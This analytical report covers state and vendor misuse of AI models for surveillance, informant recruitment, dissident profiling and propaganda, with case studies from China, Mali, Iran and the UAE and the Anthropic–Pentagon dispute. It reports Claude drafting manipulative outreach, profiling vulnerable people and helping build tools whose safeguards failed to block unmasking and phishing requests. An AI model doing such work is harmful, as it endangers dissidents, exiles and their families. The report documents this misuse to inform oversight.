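A China-based operator used Claude to help recruit informants in Syria. The operator was interested in Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that China classes as terrorist. The operator planned to find people with access to those units and pay them for reports.

Separate software first copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese, matched people's accounts across platforms and mapped who knew whom. It also profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause. The operator singled out those with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. As Anthropic points out, only someone working with China's domestic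 security services could use such relatives as leverage.

Claude scored the candidates by how approachable they seemed. It also drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies for the operator, who knew no Arabic. In a separate role as an Arabic-speaking "expert", it checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological effect. After several days of outreach, Claude formatted the results, probably for an intelligence officer who would take over the contacts. It declined some of the most severe requests, including help with covert interrogation.

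States commonly gather intelligence on armed groups, so part of this operation could have had a legitimate aim. That aim would not justify using people's families as leverage, and it does not apply to the operator's other work against Uyghur diaspora journalists, particularly those at the *Uyghur Post*.

The operator also drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at Chinese government offices, which suggests a private company. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator worked for a state security contractor rather than a state security body itself, but it describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without a similar caveat.

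### A surveillance vendor and an operator for the UAE

Companies that sell surveillance to several governments also use ordinary accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or to someone acting for it.

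The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. For each author, Claude returned a location, a political leaning and one of six categories (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. The system also sorted diaspora members into supporters and opponents of the government. The confidence ratings can easily mislead a customer, because a language model produces them in the same way as the rest of its answer, and "90% confident" need not mean that it is right nine times out of ten. To check their accuracy, the vendor would have to test the ratings on people whose views it already knew.

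The finished reports were in formal Arabic, broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives, so the customers were probably Gulf governments. The operator also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts and had Claude write posts in four languages for personas that supported the Iranian government and others that opposed it.

*When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) describes an S2T brochure found in a leak of more than 500,000 Colombian military documents. The brochure offered fake accounts for deceiving targets, advertising databases for tracking people, and an automated phishing tool that installs malware. S2T did not respond to requests for comment. The brochure supports Anthropic's attribution, though other vendors sell similar tools.

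The operation for the UAE was mostly propaganda. One operator ran a Claude persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a file of standing instructions gave the persona the goal of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one.

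The operation also profiled people who could criticise the UAE or hold it to account. The operator compiled detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, and that the UAE denies this. Claude also wrote testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE.

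A file on an MEP's votes would not be misuse, since lobbyists keep files on legislators too. Compiling dossiers on UN investigators because they criticised a government is much harder to defend. Anthropic has high confidence that UAE government officials were behind the operation. The instructions named senior officials as the intended readers, although the operator had otherwise tried to make the work untraceable.

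### What OpenAI found a year earlier

OpenAI had found similar users on ChatGPT the year before, but they mostly wanted help with plans and sales material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one who asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the tool was for a government client.

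Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and alert the authorities when people labelled "high-risk Uyghur-related" travelled. The proposal never defined that label, and an undefined label based on ethnicity fails the human rights test.

Neither user ran any monitoring in ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese agency ever used either tool. Two other users came closer to investigating people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and the other asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. A third user had it summarise the day's China-related news, including the Tiananmen anniversary and the Dalai Lama's birthday. These summaries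 were much like the daily briefings that Claude later wrote.

OpenAI concluded that these were individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. Less than a year later, Anthropic described staff manuals, official templates and daily reports. In between, OpenAI also reported a Chinese operation against dissidents, covered in The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026).

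The change is probably partly real, because newer models can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the cyber police unit relied on that ability. But the two reports are a poor measure of growth, because they cover different services and each company chose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones. Some of the people who planned tools with ChatGPT may also have run them on another model. In a separate hacking case, OpenAI found Chinese-language users whose targets included groups critical of the Communist Party. These users were researching how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

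Both companies found people preparing surveillance products for Chinese government clients. One user wanted promotional material for the "probe", and the operator in the Syrian case wrote bids for individual government offices. To find out whether such a system exists, an investigator could therefore look for local tenders, which may be public even when the accounts used to write the bids are not.

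### What the model replaced and what agencies still needed

Claude replaced a linguist in Syria, analysts at the religious affairs desk, and clerks wherever an office wanted reports in a set format. The vendor used it to sort posts and write for fake personas. Most of this is ordinary office work, so the misuse is hard to distinguish from legitimate use by the task alone. A company that follows foreign news about its brand, for example, also wants articles translated, scored and summarised every morning.

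The agencies still had to supply the data. Someone had to get into the WhatsApp groups, and the cyber police unit could query the surveillance database only because it already had access. Getting data is less of an obstacle when the targets live abroad and campaign in public, because activists need publicity and their posts, events and colleagues are easy to find. The religious affairs desk could do much of its work from social media.

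Claude could not supply state power either. A private person with the same list of 10 names could not summon anyone for questioning, stop them from petitioning, or pressure a family in Xinjiang. A file is therefore more dangerous in the hands of a police force than a marketing firm, even if every line in it is public.

### Harm to the people in the files

The harm to privacy from compiling the files is well documented in most of these cases, but the table shows much weaker evidence for what happened next. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for the groups behind the operations.

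| Operation | Documented | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Daily briefings (GTG-14022) | Lists of dissidents and recommendations for enforcement | Whether any ministry followed them |
| Police and state security (GTG-14021) | Guidance naming 10 citizens; profiles of activists; requests for event details | Whether police questioned or detained anyone, or agents went to the events |
| Religious affairs desk (GTG-14020) | Files with personal data and possible leverage; plans of religious buildings | Whether officials used the leverage or the plans |
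| Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Contact with people in Syria, including offers of payment | Whether anyone became an informant, officials pressured relatives, or the planned campaign against journalists took place |
| S2T platform (GTG-54009) | A pilot system for profiling users; a stock of fake accounts | Whether the vendor went on to phishing or hacking; Anthropic found no sign that it had |
| Operation for the UAE (GTG-84002) | Files on politicians, journalists and UN experts; coordinated posts on X | Whether the files or the testimony reached their intended audiences |

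The strongest evidence of direct contact comes from Syria, where people answered the operator's messages. In the other cases, the link between a report and an arrest or a threat is inferred from what the agencies normally do. The inference is reasonable for the 10 citizens, because the guidance assigned them to standard police measures, but weaker for the cardinals, whom Chinese police cannot simply summon.

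*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) analyses the cases that involve people abroad. The three are researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance. They argue that such files can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of their commentary, they acknowledge that Anthropic did not show that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks.

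People who had faced digital threats from abroad described fear and isolation in earlier interviews with the researchers, and some had censored themselves or given up activism. The targets of the Claude operations may react the same way if they learn of the files, but most of them probably did not know about the files at the time.

Harm may have occurred despite the missing evidence. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* notes that targeted communities often face serious risks when they report incidents, and that outsiders know little about how governments use AI systems. An exile whose relatives are visited by the police cannot know whether a chatbot wrote the file behind the visit, and the provider can see the request for the file but not the visit. An investigator would need names and dates from both the exile and the provider to connect the request to the visit.

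Outsiders also can check little of Anthropic's account, because Anthropic holds the prompts and account records. The main exceptions are the S2T brochure and the posts on X, where accounts in the UAE operation published nearly identical graphics on 4 June 2026. China's foreign ministry did not address the individual cases. According to AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026), the ministry said that it was not aware of the report and that the government opposed smears against China.

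## Surveillance systems built with a hosted model or run on local models

Providers can do less about misuse when an agency uses a model to write surveillance software than in any other context. The finished system runs on the agency's own machines, perhaps with an open-weight model inside it, so a ban disrupts the agency much less than it would disrupt one that has a chatbot write its daily briefings. The provider can act only while the agency is still building the system, and even then it may never receive the personal data.

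### Lakana 360

One Claude subscriber in Mali built a nationwide surveillance platform, Lakana 360, with Claude doing most of the engineering. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). The platform covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every inhabitant.

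Its lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The software on top of this lets ANSE officers:

- recognise a person's voice when they change SIM cards
- flag people who use encryption or a VPN, a service that hides which sites someone visits
- infer that people have met in secret
- keep watch lists of people linked to areas on a map
- match phone users against the national biometric civil registry and other state registers.

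Several of these functions defeat the precautions a careful journalist or activist would take. Someone who buys a new SIM card to call a source is still identified by their voice, and someone who installs a VPN is flagged for having it.

An officer can also enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. The operator had the warrant check removed from this component, despite Malian law. The component is now set up as a national pipeline, with the warrant control off by default and no limit on how long data is kept. Officers get no reminder of the legal requirement.

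Anthropic's account is slightly inconsistent about whether Claude wrote the dossiers. Anthropic says in one sentence that the consultant directed Claude to generate them, but elsewhere it says that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. The second version fits the other facts better, because the platform ran entirely on-premises with local models, which Anthropic does not name.

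Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with design and programming but did not stop the platform from collecting people's calls. ANSE will still need someone to fix faults and adapt the software when the networks change their equipment, and the ban may slow that work.

The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups. Nobody has publicly linked any of these cases to Lakana 360. But the platform gives a service with that record a way to look up almost anyone in the country without involving a judge or an outside company that could notice.

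### Arman and the Iranian units

The Iranian security agencies already had a surveillance system and used Claude to improve it. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two linked units, and has high confidence that both were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Both units fed data into Arman, a shared case-management system in which provincial units supply a central infrastructure. A person's file contains their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action".

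One unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to keep a database of identity records and to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 25 per working day. It is unclear how many of these profiles involved Claude. The unit gave Claude the source code for Arman's existing back end, which stores and processes the files, and had it build a web front end for officers to use.

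The same unit ran the analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At 10 seconds per tweet, a person would need about 54 eight-hour days to read them all. Claude accounts for only part of the time saved, since ordinary software has long been able to map who replies to whom. A language model can also check each tweet for what the unit regarded as opposition sentiment.

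The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude for its software engineering. Besides the Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, Claude helped it build tools to unmask users of a messaging app and find the person behind a phone number, a fake page to steal national ID details, and a bot that mass-reports Telegram accounts. Claude's safeguards did not block many of these requests, and other operators then used the tools on Iranians.

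These tools will probably stop working sooner than Lakana 360, which connects directly to the phone networks and does not depend on the layout of foreign websites. An extension that copies data from social networks tends to break when those sites redesign their pages, and the Qom unit will then need a programmer or another model to fix it.

The two units shared no code or staff, yet each used Claude to solve the same technical and usability problems with Arman. This suggests that the system was awkward to use and that its own developers had not fixed it. Anthropic also found that the units took assignments from senior officials and vetted candidates for official positions. A file could therefore keep someone from getting a job even if no officer ever visited them.

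In a separate Iranian case, GTG-30005, an account that had used Claude mainly to track US naval forces also developed software for Iranian state systems. This included parts of a domestic mass surveillance platform that combines automatic number-plate recognition with intercepted mobile device identifiers, the numbers by which a network recognises a phone. A number plate leads to a car's registered owner, while the identifiers can reveal who is in the car, so a person who borrows a car or leaves their phone at home avoids only one of the two methods. Anthropic does not say whether anyone finished or installed the platform.

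The account's operator also analysed the membership of a private 244-person Telegram group on the same day that someone exported the group's data. The speed suggests that the operator had a source inside the group or access to a member's phone.

### Open-weight models in Chinese policing and courts

Chinese agencies do not need a foreign provider at any stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model, R1, in January 2025, and local governments announced within weeks that they were using it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), collects these announcements from official posts, state media and procurement documents. Hangzhou added R1 in February 2025 to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city. The system had already helped police find a fugitive through facial recognition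 in 2020.

Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year, mentioning risk prediction, police dispatch and data analysis. A bureau in Weiyuan County, in the north-west, said its DeepSeek platform could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" and drew on video feeds and data from other sensors. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes police as still exploring the model's use for report writing as well as surveillance.

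Prosecutors and prisons use these models in ways that affect people more directly. Prison authorities in Fujian province say they use DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments, in order to predict their behaviour. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan says its DeepSeek platform warns staff in real time about detainees' abnormal emotions. Detainees there cannot opt out, and may have to explain an ordinary bad mood to staff.

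In March 2025, Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to a case-handling system that already contained other models. The system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the system recommends, by dropping a case instead of prosecuting it or seeking probation instead of prison, must explain why and submit a form for approval. Two academics with inside access to an older Shanghai system found that prosecutors told defendants the system's final recommendation but not its data, methods or accuracy.

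Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors have reason to exaggerate what they have built, and that some claims may be marketing or propaganda. They think City Brains are at an early stage of using generative AI. The announcements are good evidence that police want these tools and have installed some of them, but not that the tools work.

They also contain more detail about uses than about hosting. A county police bureau might run DeepSeek on its own servers or rent it from a Chinese cloud company, which could then see the traffic. The evidence of local use is clearer for the military. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com story about a US congressional report, reports that the armed forces explored DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks. They did so partly for software development, so the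 military may no longer need a foreign company for that either.

### Censorship and the leaked dataset

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset from a censorship system that uses a language model. It contained 133,000 examples of content for the model to evaluate, which went well beyond the usual banned topics. In one post, a business owner complained that corrupt local police were extorting entrepreneurs. References to prompts and language models in the code confirm that a model sorts the content.

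Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the leak at 300 gigabytes and 38 categories of content. Nobody has established who created the dataset, and it does not show that the model was open-weight. It does show why a censor would want a language model, which can recognise what a post is about. A keyword filter can block the name of a massacre, but it would miss the business owner's complaint if the post contained no forbidden words.

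Chinese censorship still employs many people. Ryan and colleagues looked at about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers and found that employers wanted "political acumen" and a feel for online trends, usually for 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Reviewers handle satire and coded language, and they correct the software's mistakes so that it improves. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) attributes part of the software's difficulty to fear of punishment, which leads people to censor themselves or speak in code and leaves few examples of open dissent for a model to learn from. Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, hopes this weakness will last, but the job advertisements support his account.

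ASPI found that DeepSeek and other large commercial models in China also handle the minority languages Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because serving so few speakers earns little money. But a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four languages, and one of its stated aims is a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. The laboratory also collects material from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, so its work could reach speakers abroad.

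By November 2026, state-funded language work had made progress but had not reached the commercial models that people use. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) reports that the models it examined would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, although Chinese law has long prohibited such speech. For now, a Uyghur or Mongolian speaker may be somewhat harder to monitor by machine, but police in Xinjiang have many other ways to watch people.

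### How much a weaker model matters

The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, but they are likely to remain available. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese companies to keep their models closed, yet the releases have continued. Even if the releases stopped, agencies would still have the models they have already downloaded.

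A few months' lag matters for long, difficult jobs such as designing a national platform, but much less for the tasks done inside it. Matching a phone number to an entry in a register is a database lookup, which needs no language model. Sorting posts by topic or summarising a list of calls is easy by current standards, and police were already using DeepSeek's early 2025 model for data analysis. The Malian consultant used a hosted model for the engineering and local ones inside the platform. That choice may have had as much to do with keeping intercepted calls secret as with quality.

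A weaker model makes more mistakes, which adds work for human reviewers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a censor's office screens a million harmless posts a day. A good model wrongly flags 0.5% of them and a weaker one 1%, so people have to check 5,000 or 10,000 posts. At 30 seconds a post, one reviewer can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so the office needs six reviewers with the good model and 11 with the weaker one. At the wages in ASPI's advertisements, the five extra reviewers cost between 15,000 and 30,000 yuan a month, or at most about $4,200. The weaker model would also miss more of the posts the censor wants to catch, but few governments would abandon the system for that reason.

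A surveillance system's mistakes harm the people in its files more than the agency that uses it. Early versions of a policing platform in Xinjiang wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the platform without question. An agency that follows a system this way can do a great deal of harm with a mediocre model, possibly more than with a good one.

### Would these states have built the systems anyway?

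Governments watched phone networks and kept files on dissidents long before they had language models. *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* (Shabibi, 2026) describes Kenyan telecoms surveillance that includes live phone tracing, proximity alarms and link analysis, which maps who is in contact with whom. These overlap with several functions of Lakana 360. *Doumbouya strengthens cybersecurity providers to keep closer eye on opponents* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that Mali's neighbour Guinea took the conventional route of hiring specialist firms to strengthen the regulator that monitors its calls and internet traffic.

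China's police systems also predate these models. *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, by netaskari, describes a 2017 "smart policing" drive that already aimed to give officers data they could search, watch live and use for predictions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Behind the Golden Shield* recounts that in the same year, China's outgoing security chief briefed the country's top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order. Arman, too, had a working back end before anyone showed its code to Claude.

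The objection is largely right that these states wanted such systems and could have had some version of them. It is still unclear how much sooner or more cheaply they got them, or how many fewer people they needed.

The evidence is most concrete on staffing. In Mali, one consultant with a subscription did work that would normally take a team of engineers, and in Qom a provincial office used Claude to produce a range of tools that it might otherwise have had to buy or request from the capital. But Anthropic gives no start date, hours or costs for either project. It also does not say whether ANSE could intercept calls before the consultant began. Claude contributed much less if the networks were already delivering call records and audio to ANSE, because its main contribution would then have been to make them searchable.

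The best-known figure for time saved comes from the Chinese province of Anhui, where an AI system reportedly cut the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50% to 70%. At that rate, a prosecutor could review roughly two to three times as many cases. This is an official claim about a system for routine offences such as theft and dangerous driving, so it is weak evidence about political cases. Eefung, a Chinese company that sells tools for monitoring public opinion, advertises that its product makes report writing more than ten times as efficient, but the product also relies on human experts.

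Savings on individual tasks may not reduce total spending, since an agency may well use the money to watch more people. Law considers it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's spending on stability maintenance, which a Taiwanese institute put at 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe AI in Chinese policing as a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy rather than a reform of it, and say it may create new vulnerabilities.

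A proper test would compare a project built with a model to a similar one built without it, but nobody has published such a comparison. Anthropic could provide some of the evidence, since it presumably has records of when the Malian consultant started, how many sessions the work took and how much of the code Claude wrote. The rest would have to come from contracts, budgets or people who worked on the systems.

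Besides saving money and time, a model can reduce the number of people who know what a surveillance system does. The consultant worked alone, whereas a team of engineers would have included several people who knew that the warrant check was gone, and one of them might have objected or gone to a journalist. Human staff are not a dependable safeguard, though. Huawei technicians reportedly helped Ugandan and Zambian officers spy on government opponents.

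How much Claude added also depends on what the consultant would have used instead. If Claude had refused everything from the first day, an open-weight model could probably have written much of the same code, with more errors and more work for the consultant. The refusal would then have delayed the project, perhaps for a long time because the consultant worked alone. It would also have hidden the project, since outsiders learned of Lakana 360 only because the consultant built it on a service whose provider could review how it was used.

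## Governments that buy access openly: contracts, clouds and classified networks

When an agency buys a model under contract, the provider knows who the customer is from the start, whereas Anthropic had to infer who was behind the Chinese and Malian accounts. But the provider may see much less of the agency's work than it would on an ordinary account.

A government that buys access openly is bound by a negotiated contract, which may be looser than the provider's public usage policy. The provider can object or withdraw if the government breaks the contract, but someone has to notice the breach first. The evidence would be in the logs of users' prompts and the model's answers. In a cloud tenancy, the customer often controls these logs, and the cloud company has usually promised not to open them. On a classified network, anyone who reads the logs needs a security clearance and may not discuss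 them with colleagues who lack one, so an engineer who found misuse might be unable to tell the provider's policy team what it was.

Anthropic's work for the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the best-documented example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers that the department has used since March 2025 on other companies' platforms. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or scores, change the deployed model or shut it down. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". These findings rest on declarations by Anthropic staff, which the government did not rebut.

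### The two exceptions Anthropic kept

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defence customers allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Defense Department did not at first treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

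The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two exceptions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

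On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits, which he described as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would have good reason to reject a rule that required calling a supplier in the middle of an operation.

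Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

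### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Treasury, State and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day.

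Congress gave the department the power to exclude a "supply chain risk" to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on its systems. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have been designated one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. An appeals court identified Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the cause, in an order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

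Talks continued even then. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had started to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

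Lin gave a lot of weight to the government's changing reasons. In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no way to do so, the government argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. But the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they install it, and the government did not explain in its file why those tests would fail. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the government's best answer, that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate like a piece of hardware. That is true of every provider's models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others.

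The ruling cancelled the designation under one of the two laws, along with Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and stopped agencies from enforcing Trump's order. It did not require the department to buy Claude or accept the two exceptions. The department may still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the government on 25 September by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of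 Anthropic's views on regulation, and so had not violated the company's right to free speech.

Lin had seen some of this evidence differently. The refusals the government cited in her court had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. She found that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to Claude's use in what was probably the same overseas operation.

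Appeals judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). This seems the better reading of a law about sabotage, since a supplier that states its limits in the contract is not subverting anything. For now, the majority's reading allows the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the ban did not extend to the rest of the government or to contractors' unrelated business.

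On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's provisional order was also open in October, after a pause to wait for the Washington case.

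Congress may settle the question first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing in Lin's court, mentions a clause in a defence bill that would stop the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. Without such a rule, a provider that negotiates with the Pentagon risks losing more than the contract itself. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

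### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that, unlike Anthropic, it is democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and judges can enforce it. A company could also change its terms for commercial reasons, or interpret them in a way the armed forces did not expect. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News (2026) that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The appeals court majority likewise left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks.

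The department also said during the dispute that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. If that is right about the law, the exception would add only a chance for the supplier to dispute what "mass surveillance" means. For example, an analyst might not know whether the contract allows searching a large set of foreign messages that includes some from Americans.

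Anthropic's best argument is that the law allows more than most people would expect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get long-term location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records collected from apps and advertising. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it buys. It had allowed its staff to search American phone locations only five times in two and a half years, but this restraint came from its own rules, which it could change.

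A lack of staff also used to limit what an agency could do with the data it bought. Suppose an agency buys the movements of a million phones, and an analyst needs 20 minutes per phone to work out where the owner lives, works, worships and protests. The job would take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 170 years for one full-time analyst. A model can do this work without the analysts. None of the steps has to involve an unlawful search, so a contract that allows "all lawful uses" would permit it.

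The department's assurance does not remove this concern. If the department counts only illegal monitoring as mass surveillance, it can truthfully say it has no interest in mass surveillance and still buy and analyse data on millions of people. The dispute is therefore partly about a definition, which a contract could settle by specifying the data and searches it prohibits.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. Writing for the group, Guariglia (2026) argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the government should not penalise companies that don't want to take part in mass surveillance. He notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech. A provider that refuses a contract term without saying anything in public may therefore have less protection than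 Anthropic did.

Anthropic has the stronger case on the surveillance exception, because surveillance can be legal and still fail the human rights test. The government is right that a supplier's terms are a poor permanent substitute for legislation. These terms also protect only Americans, and neither side proposed a limit on mass surveillance of people in other countries, whom the human rights test also covers.

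### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the department on 27 February, within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some clauses. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. Intelligence activities that involve private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several surveillance laws and directives. The original text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, which suggests that some constrained monitoring was acceptable.

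After public criticism, OpenAI announced two additions on 2 March. The first bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. Under the second, the ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. This gave OpenAI, at least on paper, a limit on the use of purchased data, which had worried Anthropic. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

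OpenAI argues that its terms are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safety software around them, including classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

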